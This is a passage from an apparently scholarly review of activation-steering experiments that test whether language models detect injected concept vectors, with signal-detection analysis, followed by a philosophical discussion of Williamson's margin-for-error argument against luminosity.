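Macar and colleagues also measured how well different quantities predict each concept's detection rate. They report R², the share of the variation between concepts that a prediction explains, for concepts they left out of the fitting. The projection onto the mean-difference direction gave an R² of 0.309, and the full concept vector gave 0.444. With 4,500 transcoder features from the layers after the injection, R² rose to 0.624.

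The rise from 0.444 to 0.624 suggests that these layers transform the vectors in ways that a linear prediction misses. But some of the features lie close to the final answer, and a feature there could predict a "yes" without helping to cause it. Even with these features, more than a third of the variation between concepts is unexplained. Part of it is noise, because the replies vary randomly and the language model that judges them makes mistakes.

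The detailed evidence for carriers and gates comes from one model, largely because suitable transcoders were available for it. Zou and colleagues point out that a transcoder only approximates an MLP, so its features may not match the model's own computation exactly. The layer-45 result does not depend on transcoders, so it is the safer of the two main findings.

Other models may produce a threshold differently. The models that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned in *Steering Awareness* turn injected vectors towards a shared detection direction. A map that could rotate and shift the vectors reproduced this direction fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means identical direction), whereas one that could only rescale them reached 0.44. A model can then compare its position along the shared direction with a fixed level, which also gives a threshold. However, this mechanism may come from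 the training, and models that never practised the task may not have it.

It is also unclear how Gemma3-27B determines what counts as normal activity. Lindsey notes that a simple detector could compare activations with one fixed baseline, but that normal activations depend on the prompt. Macar and colleagues had the right baseline because they always compared injected and uninjected runs on the same prompt. The model has no uninjected run to compare with, and their experiments don't show what it uses instead.

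This gap matters for Singh and colleagues' doubts about introspection. The known parts of the circuit may merely be responding to irregularity. Carriers respond to subjects and turns of phrase, gates respond to contexts in which "no" is likely, and neither requires a representation of the model's own state. Such a representation could still exist among the many features that no one has examined.

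## Can the detection threshold be moved?

In the simplified gate model, a detection threshold can fall either because the injection leaves stronger evidence or because the default "No" becomes weaker. Researchers have raised detection rates by rewording the prompt, training the model, and adding a second vector that is always on. In one case, training raised the share of injections a model reported from 7.9% to 95.5%. It is harder to tell whether such changes make the model more sensitive or only lower its criterion for reporting an injection.

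### Signals behind a "no"

A new prompt can turn a miss into a report only if the injection has left a trace in the model, and it often has. Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that even when the model denies the injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers is often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it is without a vector. The ratio falls again in the late layers.

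An injection can raise the odds of "yes" a thousandfold and still usually leave the answer unchanged. Suppose "no" is 100,000 times as likely as "yes" on a control trial. After the increase, "no" is still 100 times as likely, so the model says "yes" on about 1% of trials. An experimenter who only counts answers would see almost no effect at this strength, although the effect inside the model is large.

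*Latent Introspection* describes a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model for programming. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42, but the logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48. The difference between injection and control trials peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could approach 100%, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

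They suggest three explanations for the late drop, all untested. Post-training may have discouraged the model from claiming unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in pretraining text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. Gates like those in Gemma3-27B could also produce the drop, but no one has looked for them in this model.

A high probability of "yes" in the logit lens at layer 60 shows that the information is present in a form the output layer could use. It isn't a finished answer that the last layers then reverse. Ferrara's linear probe gave weaker evidence that the information was present in a usable form, because the probe had to be trained on labelled examples to pick out the relevant activations.

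### How much the prompt matters

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch the vector off after an opening message and a short prewritten reply. They then ask the model about an injected thought and start its reply with "The answer is". They record the probability that the next word is "yes", averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the opening message. It explains how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's study, which reports that models can sometimes notice injected concepts. With the document, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

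A greater readiness to say yes can't explain this result. The document raised the "Yes" logit relative to the "No" logit by about 1.4 on control trials. The same increase on injection trials would have raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to about 1.2%. If the average probabilities are treated as hit and false-positive rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2, while c falls from 2.8 to 1.3. The first d′ is very imprecise because it depends on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, but rounding can't explain an increase this large.

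The document also makes the opening message longer, so the vector, which is active throughout that message, acts on more tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues controlled for this with filler texts of the same length, including an article about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology. None of these raised balanced accuracy above 57%, compared with 70% for the informative document.

However, the information doesn't have to be correct. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights, balanced accuracy with the same document was 84%. Accuracy was also high when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", at 68% without a document and 84% with the meaningless filler. But a model could answer this vaguer question correctly just because the concept is prominent, without detecting that anyone put it there.

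Results on control questions do not fully rule out a less specific effect. Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest increase on the injection question was 39.1 points, but with several other prompts the probability shifted more on the confusing questions than on the injection question.

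The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Its balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, and its false-positive rate rose to 97%. These figures imply that it said "yes" on about 73% of injection trials, compared with 97% of trials without an injection, so the injection made "yes" less likely. A loss of confidence would produce this pattern by moving a firm "yes" towards "no". In Qwen2.5-72B, the document raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but the unrelated documents helped about as much.

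Psychologists can shift an observer's criterion for reporting a signal by changing how common the observer thinks the signal is. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues similarly told Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B that only 20% of trials would contain an injection, when the true share was 50%, and asked them to be conservative. Both models still reported injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

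A prompt that left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual had a clearer effect. In both models, the detection rate fell and the false-positive rate rose. A change in the criterion would move both rates in the same direction, so this prompt must have lowered d′.

### What post-training changes

The base version of Gemma3-27B says yes on about 40% of trials with or without an injection, so some later stage of training must teach it to answer differently in the two cases. To find the stage, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy of the model after each one. After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred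 and one rejected. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β[(log π(y₊) − log π₀(y₊)) − (log π(y₋) − log π₀(y₋))])

y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before this stage, β is a scale factor and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

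OLMo had a high false-positive rate after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, the rate fell to about 0%, and the model reported injections more often on injection trials than on control trials for the first time. The researchers trained their own variants on 5,000 pairs to find out which part of DPO matters. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate at layer 25 and strength 4.

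| Version of OLMo | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised version, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Supervised version, then imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Supervised version, then DPO with randomly assigned preferences | +0.6 |
| Supervised version, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
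| Base version, then DPO without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

Good examples alone did not help, so the contrast between a better and a worse reply seems to matter. The subject of the pairs matters much less. When the researchers left out each of eight subject areas in turn, including code, mathematics and safety, the difference stayed between 8.3 and 14.2 points. But DPO can't be the whole explanation for Gemma3-27B, because the same method gave at most 4.6 points on its base version, compared with 38.2 on the finished model.

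The negative values in the table suggest another possible explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo said yes less often with an injection than without one. This would happen if its default answer was "yes" and the injection made it less confident. DPO changed the default to "no", so the same loss of confidence would make "yes" more likely. The difference could therefore change sign even if the model processed injections as before. Asking the supervised and DPO versions unrelated questions during injections would test this.

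In Gemma3-27B, there is better evidence that post-training created something new. Replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP lowers the detection rate in the finished model but makes no meaningful difference in the base model, where the gates also respond much more weakly to injections.

Macar and colleagues also trained five finished models on about 1,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply acknowledged internal states, or functional counterparts of them, and the rejected reply denied having any. Detection rates rose in most models, and false positives stayed near zero. False positives became much more common when the preferred replies were instead written in an emotional style. Training on pairs whose preferred replies were tentatively worded had no effect.

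### More sensitive, or readier to say yes?

Macar and colleagues report that weakening Gemma3-27B's learned tendency to refuse raised its detection rate at injection strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. A lower criterion for reporting a concept would raise both rates, but the detection rate rose much more than the false-positive rate.

After the change, d′ = z(63.8%) − z(7.3%) = 0.353 + 1.454 ≈ 1.81. The earlier d′ depends on the true false-positive rate, which the measured 0% does not determine. The table shows two possibilities.

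| | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first assumption | 10.8% | 1% | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Before, second assumption | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| After | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

Sensitivity rose by about two thirds if the true false-positive rate was 1%, but did not rise at all if it was 0.1%. The criterion fell in both cases, meaning that the model became readier to say yes. The data therefore can't show whether the change also raised sensitivity.

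The two explanations fit equally well if the true false-positive rate is about 0.12%, or one in roughly 850 control trials. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower, the researchers would need about 2,600 control trials with no false positives. They would also have to decide which prompts to include, since some trial numbers trigger false positives. Reading the probability of "yes" from the logits, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do, would require far fewer trials.

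*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents the result as evidence that models have more introspective capability than they show by default. This could be true even if d′ were unchanged, because a lower criterion alone would turn some misses into reports, though it would also produce more false positives.

### A vector that is always on

Another of Macar and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence for a change in sensitivity. They trained a bias vector, a single vector that the model adds to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it with 400 concepts. The target reply was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the name of the concept on injection trials, and a denial on control trials. They then tested it with 100 other concepts.

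The best results came from a bias vector in layer 29 of Gemma3-27B. It raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, the introspection rate by 54.7 and the forced identification rate by 21.9. False positives stayed at 0%.

A lower criterion alone is very unlikely to have produced this result. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal noise, the criterion would have to drop by at least 2.3 standard deviations to raise the detection rate by 74.7 points, whatever the initial rate. The same drop would raise the false-positive rate on control trials, which could have stayed below 1% only if it had started at about two in a million or less. Normal curves are unreliable for events this rare, but a rise in sensitivity is still a much more plausible explanation.

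The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether there is an injection. It can still raise sensitivity by changing how later layers respond to their input. For example, if a component is inactive below a certain input level, the bias vector can bring its input close to that level, so that a small addition from an injection activates it. The vector also improved detection of injections in layers after the one where it was added, so it doesn't have to act on the injected vector directly.

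The bias vector may lower the criterion as well. Macar and colleagues examined it with the logit lens and found a general push towards "yes" in layers 33 to 36. The vector also suppressed L45 F9959, the gate with the strongest push towards "No". They conclude that the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively and amplifies mechanisms that already exist.

The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-report. One test measured how well the model could distinguish its own replies from those someone else had written in its name. With the bias vector, it correctly flagged 16.1% of the other person's replies as not its own, down from 36.3%, and wrongly flagged 3.1% of its own replies, down from 5.6%. Its d′ on this task therefore fell from about 1.24 to 0.88. The model also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer to a test question, and its explanations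 were about half as long.

### Detectors made by fine-tuning

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injections, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 others. Detection rose from 7.9% to 95.5% in the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 8.1% to 43.3% in the weakest, Llama 3 8B. No model reported an injection on trials without one.

The training harmed other abilities, especially in Gemma 2 9B, whose score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Rivera and Africa could adjust the size of the effect by applying only part of the change in the weights. With half of the change applied, Gemma detected 43% of injections and scored 78.1% in mathematics. With nine tenths applied, it detected all of them but scored 33.2%.

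To explain why a model can learn this task, Rivera and Africa treat detection as a statistical problem. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, and an injection adds αv to them. How easily a detector can separate the two cases depends on the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the activations normally vary little. If the noise were independent and had the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the SNR would be α times the length of v, divided by σ. A vector of length 6 at strength 1 would then have an SNR of 3 if σ were 2, but only 0.5 if σ were 12.

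The formula comes from the best possible detector for normally distributed noise. It subtracts the activation expected for the prompt, μ, from the actual activation, H′, and calculates

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H′ − μ)

Writing δ for vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the average of s is 0 without an injection and αδ with one, and its standard deviation is √δ in both cases. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives α√δ, so the SNR is the d′ of this detector. The detector says yes when s exceeds a fixed limit. If that limit lies k standard deviations above the average for control trials, then

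false-positive rate = Φ(−k)

detection rate = Φ(SNR − k)

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion.

In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Rivera and Africa attribute this steep rise to the SNR passing a critical value. The next table compares these rates with those of two hypothetical detectors that both have an SNR of 3α, one with a strict criterion (k = 3) and the other with a lenient one (k = 1).

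| Strength | SNR | Strict detector | Lenient detector | Gemma 2 9B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 98% | 56% |
| 2 | 6 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The SNR grows in proportion to injection strength, with no jump at strength 1, but the strict detector reports almost no injections at 0.5 and almost all of them at 2. A detector reports half of the injections when the SNR equals k, which is set by the detector. Lowering k from 3 to 1 therefore lowers the detection threshold, the strength at which half of the injections are reported, from 1 to about 0.33, while d′ stays the same at every strength.

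The Gaussian detector doesn't fit Gemma's results exactly. A curve through the 56% and 94% detection rates predicts 29% detection at strength 0.5 and a false-positive rate of about 10%. A steeper curve with an even stricter criterion fits the two lower strengths, and a few concepts with unusually weak traces could explain the 6% of injections missed at strength 2. Gemma misses injections at strength 0.5 even though its training included examples at that strength.

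The formula also predicts that a detector trained on one set of directions will miss others. Rivera and Africa made their training vectors by subtracting a baseline, much as Lindsey does. They then tested Gemma on vectors made by other methods and rescaled to the same length. It detected 89% to 96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.8 or higher, and 64% of those at 0.70. It detected between 1% and 9% of those below 0.3, which included vectors from principal component analysis.

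With a strict criterion, this gradual loss of similarity also causes a sharp drop in the detection rate. If the noise is equal in all directions, only the part of a vector along the expected direction contributes to the SNR. For the strict detector at strength 2, a similarity of 0.70 reduces the SNR from 6 to 4.2 and the detection rate to 88%. A similarity of 0.29 reduces the SNR to about 1.7 and the detection rate to about 10%.

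Gemma detected none of the random vectors in this test. It had been trained to deny injections of random vectors, so the training lowered the detection threshold for only one family of vectors. An experimenter who injected principal-component vectors into the same model would conclude that it could hardly detect injections.

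## What does the margin-for-error principle claim?

Timothy Williamson set out the margin-for-error principle in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), in an argument about what people can know of their own minds. He argues that someone can feel cold, attend to the feeling as closely as possible and still be unable to know that they feel cold. This contradicts Descartes, who thought it self-evident that nothing can be in the mind without the mind being aware of it. Williamson's counterexamples all lie close to the point where the feeling stops. In these cases the person lacks knowledge, but need not hold a mistaken belief or give a wrong report.

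### Luminous conditions

Williamson's argument is about conditions, such as feeling cold, that obtain in some cases and not in others. A case is a particular person at a particular time in a possible world, which need not be the actual one. A condition is luminous if, in every case in which it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it does. A person can be in a position to know something without knowing it. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, quotes Williamson's explanation that nothing can be blocking the person's path to knowledge, so they will know the answer if they do what they can to settle the question.

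Many conditions are obviously not luminous. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker gives the example of having hands, because someone who is blind and paralysed may have hands without being in a position to know it. Being in pain, feeling cold and having a certain belief are much better candidates. Williamson sets aside trivial conditions, which hold in every case or in none, and claims that almost no others are luminous. He tests this claim on feeling cold because it seems as good a candidate as any.

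### The slowly warming morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She concentrates all morning on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Number the milliseconds from 0 at dawn to n at noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, presents the argument as four premises that cannot all be true:

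1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at step i, she knows at step i that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at step i that she feels cold, she feels cold at step i + 1.
3. She feels cold at step 0.
4. She does not feel cold at step n.

By premise 3, she feels cold at step 0, so by premise 1 she knows it. Premise 2 then implies that she feels cold at step 1. By premise 1 she knows this too, and so she feels cold at step 2. If the morning lasts six hours, 21.6 million repetitions imply that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 4.

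Premises 3 and 4 are stipulated in the story, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error. Williamson rejects luminosity. Suppose step k is the last one at which she feels cold. She does not feel cold at step k + 1, so by premise 2 she does not know at step k that she feels cold.

Strictly, the argument shows only that she lacks knowledge for this one millisecond. If knowing that she feels cold required her to keep feeling cold for the next ten seconds, she would not know it during the last ten seconds of feeling cold. The width of the margin depends on which cases are similar enough to matter, and the principle does not specify which ones are.

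The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. But premise 2 goes from knowing that one feels cold to feeling cold a millisecond later, so it can be applied again only if premise 1 is used to infer knowledge from that feeling. If premise 2 instead went from feeling cold to feeling cold a millisecond later, it would lead to the absurd conclusion without luminosity.

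The argument does not depend on "cold" being vague. Srinivasan supposes we define feeling cold precisely, as experiencing at least 100 units of some sensation. A person at exactly 100 units definitely feels cold, but is very close to a case in which they don't. She calls such cases liminal, to distinguish them from cases that are borderline because a word is vague.

### Why knowledge might need a margin

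Williamson supports premise 2 by appealing to the limits on how finely people can tell things apart. De Rizzo retells his example of Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo can know that the tree is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he cannot know that it is not 665 inches tall, because his eyesight is not good enough to rule out a height so close to the true one. His knowledge has to leave a margin around the actual height. According to premise 2, the woman's knowledge of her own feelings needs a margin for the same reason.

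A defender of luminosity could reply that people might discriminate perfectly between their own sensations, even if they can't do so with distant trees. Srinivasan considers this a serious drawback of the reply, but she also thinks that some of Williamson's remarks about discrimination come close to assuming his conclusion. She therefore relies more on another of his requirements, safety.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Suppose you guess correctly which number someone is thinking of. You don't know the number, because they could easily have been thinking of another one while you made the same guess. Srinivasan gives a similar example in which a prankster projects images of rain onto a screen outside a window. Someone looks out and believes it is raining, which happens to be true. But if the rain had just stopped, they would have believed the same thing, so they don't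 know it is raining.

Philosophers often state the requirement like this:

Belief-safety: a person knows p in a given case only if p is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which they believe p.

Berker points out that belief-safety is not yet a margin-for-error principle. Belief-safety rules out knowledge when the person has a false belief in a similar case, whereas premise 2 rules it out when the condition does not hold in a similar case, whatever the person believes there. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief that morning. Her last true belief could then be safe, although premise 2 implies that it is not knowledge.

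Premise 2 would follow directly from a stronger requirement, that whatever a person knows must be true in all similar cases, including those in which they don't believe it. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, calls this content-safety and argues that it is the wrong requirement. Berker illustrates the problem with someone who looks at a green leaf and believes that it is green. The leaf could easily have been brown, but then the person would have seen that it was brown and not believed that it was green. The possibility of a brown leaf therefore shouldn't prevent them from knowing that this one is green.

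We could also close the gap by assuming that if the woman believes she feels cold at one step, she also believes it at the next. But then she would still believe at noon that she feels cold, which contradicts the story. Premise 2 needs better support than either of these.

### Could feelings and beliefs change together?

Critics of the argument use this gap to defend luminosity. If a feeling and the belief about it necessarily occur together, the belief can't outlast the feeling, so the belief needs no margin to protect it from error.

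Weatherson imagines a man, Mr Davis, whose feeling of cold and belief that he feels cold are the same brain state. He never has the belief without the feeling, so even his last such belief before the feeling stops is safe. Mr Davis may also form a separate judgement by observing his feelings, and this judgement could persist after the feeling has gone. Weatherson accepts that Williamson's argument may well show that such a judgement isn't knowledge. But luminosity requires only that Mr Davis is in a position to know that he feels cold, and the first belief may be enough for that.

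Berker's version of the objection requires only that if someone has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, and believes that they do, then they really do feel cold. The feeling and the belief don't have to be the same brain state. Philosophers who consider feelings luminous often already accept some link of this kind, and Berker argues that Williamson would beg the question against them if he simply assumed that there was none.

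Both objections have limits. Weatherson doesn't claim that people are built like Mr Davis, which he considers an open empirical and philosophical question. He also thinks that few conditions could be linked to beliefs in this way. For example, knowing where to buy the best Guinness doesn't make a person believe that they know it, and he accepts Williamson's argument for states like this.

### Srinivasan's appeal to dispositions

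Srinivasan first replies to critics who think that the belief merely happens to stop at the right moment. Safety covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so it requires that the woman made no mistake this morning and would have made none on any sufficiently similar possible morning.

To show that there is such a morning, Srinivasan assumes, as an empirical matter, that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe the same thing in very similar situations. For example, someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it contains a lot of them is disposed to believe the same of a jar with 999. They may not form that belief when they see the second jar, but they easily could.

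The same assumption applies to the last step at which the woman feels cold. If she believes at that step that she feels cold, she is disposed to believe it one step later, when she no longer feels cold. Even if her belief happened to stop in time this morning, in some very similar possible case it continues and is false. Her true belief at the last step is therefore unsafe and not knowledge, as premise 2 requires.

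Berker objects that a chain of such possible cases would lead to someone who feels extremely hot but believes that they feel cold, which may not be possible. Srinivasan replies that each case in the chain only has to be similar to its neighbours. The last case may be very different from an ordinary morning. It might involve someone who distrusts their own feelings because of prolonged psychological priming. Such a remote possibility does not threaten anyone's knowledge on an ordinary morning.

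This reply doesn't work against Mr Davis, because he cannot have the belief without the feeling. For constitutive links like this, Srinivasan develops Williamson's second defence, which uses degrees of confidence. Confidence here means how far someone relies on a claim in their reasoning, which can differ from the odds at which they would bet on it. De Rizzo recounts Williamson's example of Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets. She would bet at very long odds that her ticket will lose, but she may not rely on that at all when she makes plans. Her confidence that it will lose could then be zero.

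The second defence replaces belief-safety with a stricter requirement:

Confidence-safety is the principle that a person knows p in a given case only if p is also true in all sufficiently similar cases where their confidence in p is the same or slightly lower.

Srinivasan illustrates the principle with someone who looks at a row of real barns and a row of fake ones behind it. Suppose the threshold for belief is 70% confidence. The person is 70% confident that the first row consists of barns and 69% confident that the second does, so they have no false belief. But it seems odd to say they know the first row consists of barns when they are almost as confident about the fakes.

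Now suppose that the woman believes she feels cold exactly when she does. At the last step where she feels cold, she is just confident enough to believe it. At the next step, she no longer feels cold, and her confidence is slightly too low for belief. She never has a false belief, but she is almost as confident that she feels cold after this has become false. By confidence-safety, she therefore did not know at the previous step that she felt cold.

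Berker finds this too strict. He imagines someone whose confidence rises and falls exactly with how cold they feel, and who believes that they feel cold exactly when they do. He argues that such a person is as reliable as anyone could be. Srinivasan compares this person to Henry, who watches a glass fill with water and whose confidence that it is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. Matching confidence to quantity in this way is far from perfectly reliable, because when the glass is only one-fifth full, Henry is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although it obviously isn't.

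A better judge's confidence would stay near zero until just before the halfway mark and then rise steeply. Even this judge would fail confidence-safety at the boundary if the rise were continuous. But if the judge's confidence jumped from zero to the level required for belief exactly when the glass became half full, they could know that it was half full from the first moment. Srinivasan accepts that a creature whose confidence in its feelings jumped this way could have luminous feelings, but she denies that people are like this.

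Premise 2 therefore depends on how a creature's beliefs, or its confidence, vary between similar cases, so it need not hold for every possible mind. The belief version of the argument is more secure, but it leaves out conditions with a constitutive link to belief. The confidence version covers these too, but it relies on a requirement that not everyone will accept. Someone who thinks the person looking at the barns does know that the first row is real has no reason to accept this requirement for feelings. Critics can also deny that neighbouring steps are similar in the relevant sense, and Williamson concedes that judgements of similarity and judgements about knowledge depend on each other.

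One can reject the argument without accepting luminosity. According to its abstract, *Anti-luminosity* concludes that the argument about feeling cold fails, but still refutes the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. For that claim to be true, the woman would have to know that she feels cold whenever she does, and know that she doesn't whenever she doesn't.

### Why belief is a harder case

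De Rizzo asks whether Williamson's arguments also show that people can have beliefs without being in a position to know that they have them. One of these arguments uses Magoo and his tree to show that people don't always know what they know. Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. He also knows that if it were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it is not 1 inch tall. If he always knew what he knew, he could come to know that the tree is not 2 inches tall, then by the same reasoning that it is not 3 inches tall, and so on up to 666 inches. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

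If the argument is about belief instead of knowledge, it ends with Magoo believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall. This belief is false, but having a false belief is not a contradiction, so the argument can't show that people sometimes have a belief without believing that they have it. De Rizzo also shows that the argument fails if one assumes only that Magoo always knows what he believes. He may believe that the tree is not a certain height without knowing that it isn't, so he can't use that height to rule out the next one.

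The warming-morning argument carries over more easily. The condition is now that the woman believes she feels cold, and premise 2 says that if she knows at one step that she has this belief, she still has it at the next. Confidence-safety supports this version only if Srinivasan's assumption holds for the woman's confidence about her own beliefs, meaning that this confidence changes gradually when the belief itself disappears.

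De Rizzo argues that a person's confidence that they believe something may not change gradually. Several theories of self-knowledge closely connect a belief to the belief that one has it. On one view, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Applied to confidence, such a theory could mean that people are fully confident that they believe p once they are confident enough in p to believe it, and have no such confidence below that point. A small change in their confidence in p could then produce a sudden jump in their confidence that they believe it. In her reply, Srinivasan allows that a creature like this could be luminous.

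In another version, a person's confidence that they believe p always equals their confidence in p, so there is no jump. De Rizzo compares such a person to a device that displays a thermometer's current reading. When the thermometer moves from 20 to 21 degrees, the display changes to 21, and this doesn't cast doubt on the earlier display of 20.

The comparison is less persuasive than the case of the sudden jump. The device stops relying on the reading of 20 degrees once it is false, but someone whose confidence declines gradually is almost as confident that they have a belief just after losing it, which confidence-safety forbids.

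Even the first version depends on whether human confidence jumps. De Rizzo finds some indirect support in psychological research on how people judge their own decisions, but doesn't consider it conclusive. He concludes that the argument against the luminosity of belief is incomplete. Whether it succeeds depends on how people form beliefs about their beliefs.

### Ignorance, error and inconsistency

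Williamson's conclusion is easy to confuse with two claims about how people behave near a boundary:

- Ignorance: near the boundary, people lack knowledge of whether they are in the condition.
- Error: near the boundary, their beliefs about it are often false.
- Inconsistency: near the boundary, their reports vary, so that they say yes on one occasion and no on another in the same situation.

The margin-for-error principle supports only the claim about ignorance. We can illustrate this with a simpler morning of ten steps, in which everyone feels cold at steps 1 to 6 and nobody does from step 7 onwards. The table shows how four invented people answer if the researcher repeats the morning many times.

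| Person | Says they feel cold | Gives no answer | Says they don't feel cold | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Steps 1–6 | Never | Steps 7–10 | None |
| Cautious | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–8 | Steps 9–10 | None |
| Slow | Steps 1–8 | Never | Steps 9–10 | All at steps 7 and 8 |
| Wavering | Steps 1–4, half the time at 5–8 | Never | Steps 9–10, half the time at 5–8 | Half at steps 5–8 |

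None of the four feels cold at step 7, so by premise 2 none of them knows at step 6 that they feel cold. Yet the exact person is always right, the slow person is wrong at the same two steps every time, and only the wavering person's answers vary. Knowing that the principle applies to all four is therefore not enough to predict how often each will be wrong or whether their answers will vary.

If someone answers both yes and no in the same situation, one of the answers is false, so this kind of inconsistency involves error. A person who holds a false belief lacks knowledge, because one can only know what is true. These inferences don't work in reverse, since the slow person shows that error doesn't require inconsistency, and the exact person shows that a lack of knowledge doesn't require error.

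The argument implies that the exact person's true belief that they feel cold at step 6 isn't knowledge, even though they make no mistakes on either side of the boundary. On the belief version, this is because they could easily have said the same at step 7, where it would have been false. One sufficiently similar possible case is enough to make a belief unsafe, however rarely such cases occur. The confidence version doesn't require even a possible false belief, because it is enough that their confidence at step 7 is only slightly lower.

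Safety doesn't require people to recognise the condition every time, either. In *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, Egré (2006) distinguishes safety, which means avoiding false beliefs in similar cases, from robustness, which means tending to have true beliefs in them. At step 4, the cautious person may know that they feel cold. At step 5, they feel almost the same but form no belief. This shows a lack of robustness, but it doesn't make their belief at step 4 unsafe, because they have no false belief at step 5.

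Predicting how often people will be wrong near a boundary requires a theory of how they form their beliefs. For example, if random noise affects people's sense of how cold they are, they may well make more mistakes near the boundary than far from it. But that prediction comes from the noise, and it would hold even if knowledge needed no margin for error. The same applies to a language model's reports of injected concepts.

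### Being right about oneself without luminosity

Merlo's *Privileged access without luminosity* uses a similar distinction to defend the idea that people have special access to their own minds. It separates authority, which means that people's beliefs about their mental states are generally sound, from availability, which means that people are in a position to know their mental states. Williamson's argument challenges availability but not authority.

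The cautious person in the table behaves as Merlo thinks a rational person might. At step 6 they feel too warm to believe they feel cold, but too cold to believe they don't, so they suspend judgement. All the beliefs they do form can be true, and could even amount to knowledge. Feeling cold is still not luminous for them, because at step 6 they feel cold without being in a position to know it.

Merlo also proposes a weaker form of availability that is compatible with Williamson's argument. Even when someone can't know that they feel cold, they may be able to know that they feel barely cold, which is a satisfactory answer to how cold they feel. He compares this to a weather station that can establish that the wind speed is between 12.3 and 12.5 miles per hour, but not that it is exactly 12.43. Its owner still has a good answer about the wind speed. Merlo doesn't argue that people always have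 such answers about their minds, only that Williamson's argument doesn't rule it out.

The margin matters most for very precise descriptions. Suppose a condition covers only one exact combination of everything a person currently feels and thinks. The slightest mental change would end it, so every case of the condition is very close to a case where it doesn't hold. If the person's confidence changes gradually, they can almost never know that they are in this exact condition. But they may know that they are tired, happy and somewhat thirsty, because these less precise descriptions would still be true if they felt slightly different.

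## Do misreports cluster around the detection threshold?

A model misreports an injection when it gives a false answer, and which answers are false depends on the question. Researchers usually ask whether the model detects an injected thought and count "yes" as correct on every injection trial. The correct answer is then "no" at strength 0 and "yes" at any higher strength, however weak the injection. This makes "yes" correct on both sides of the detection threshold, the strength at which the model's replies change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes".

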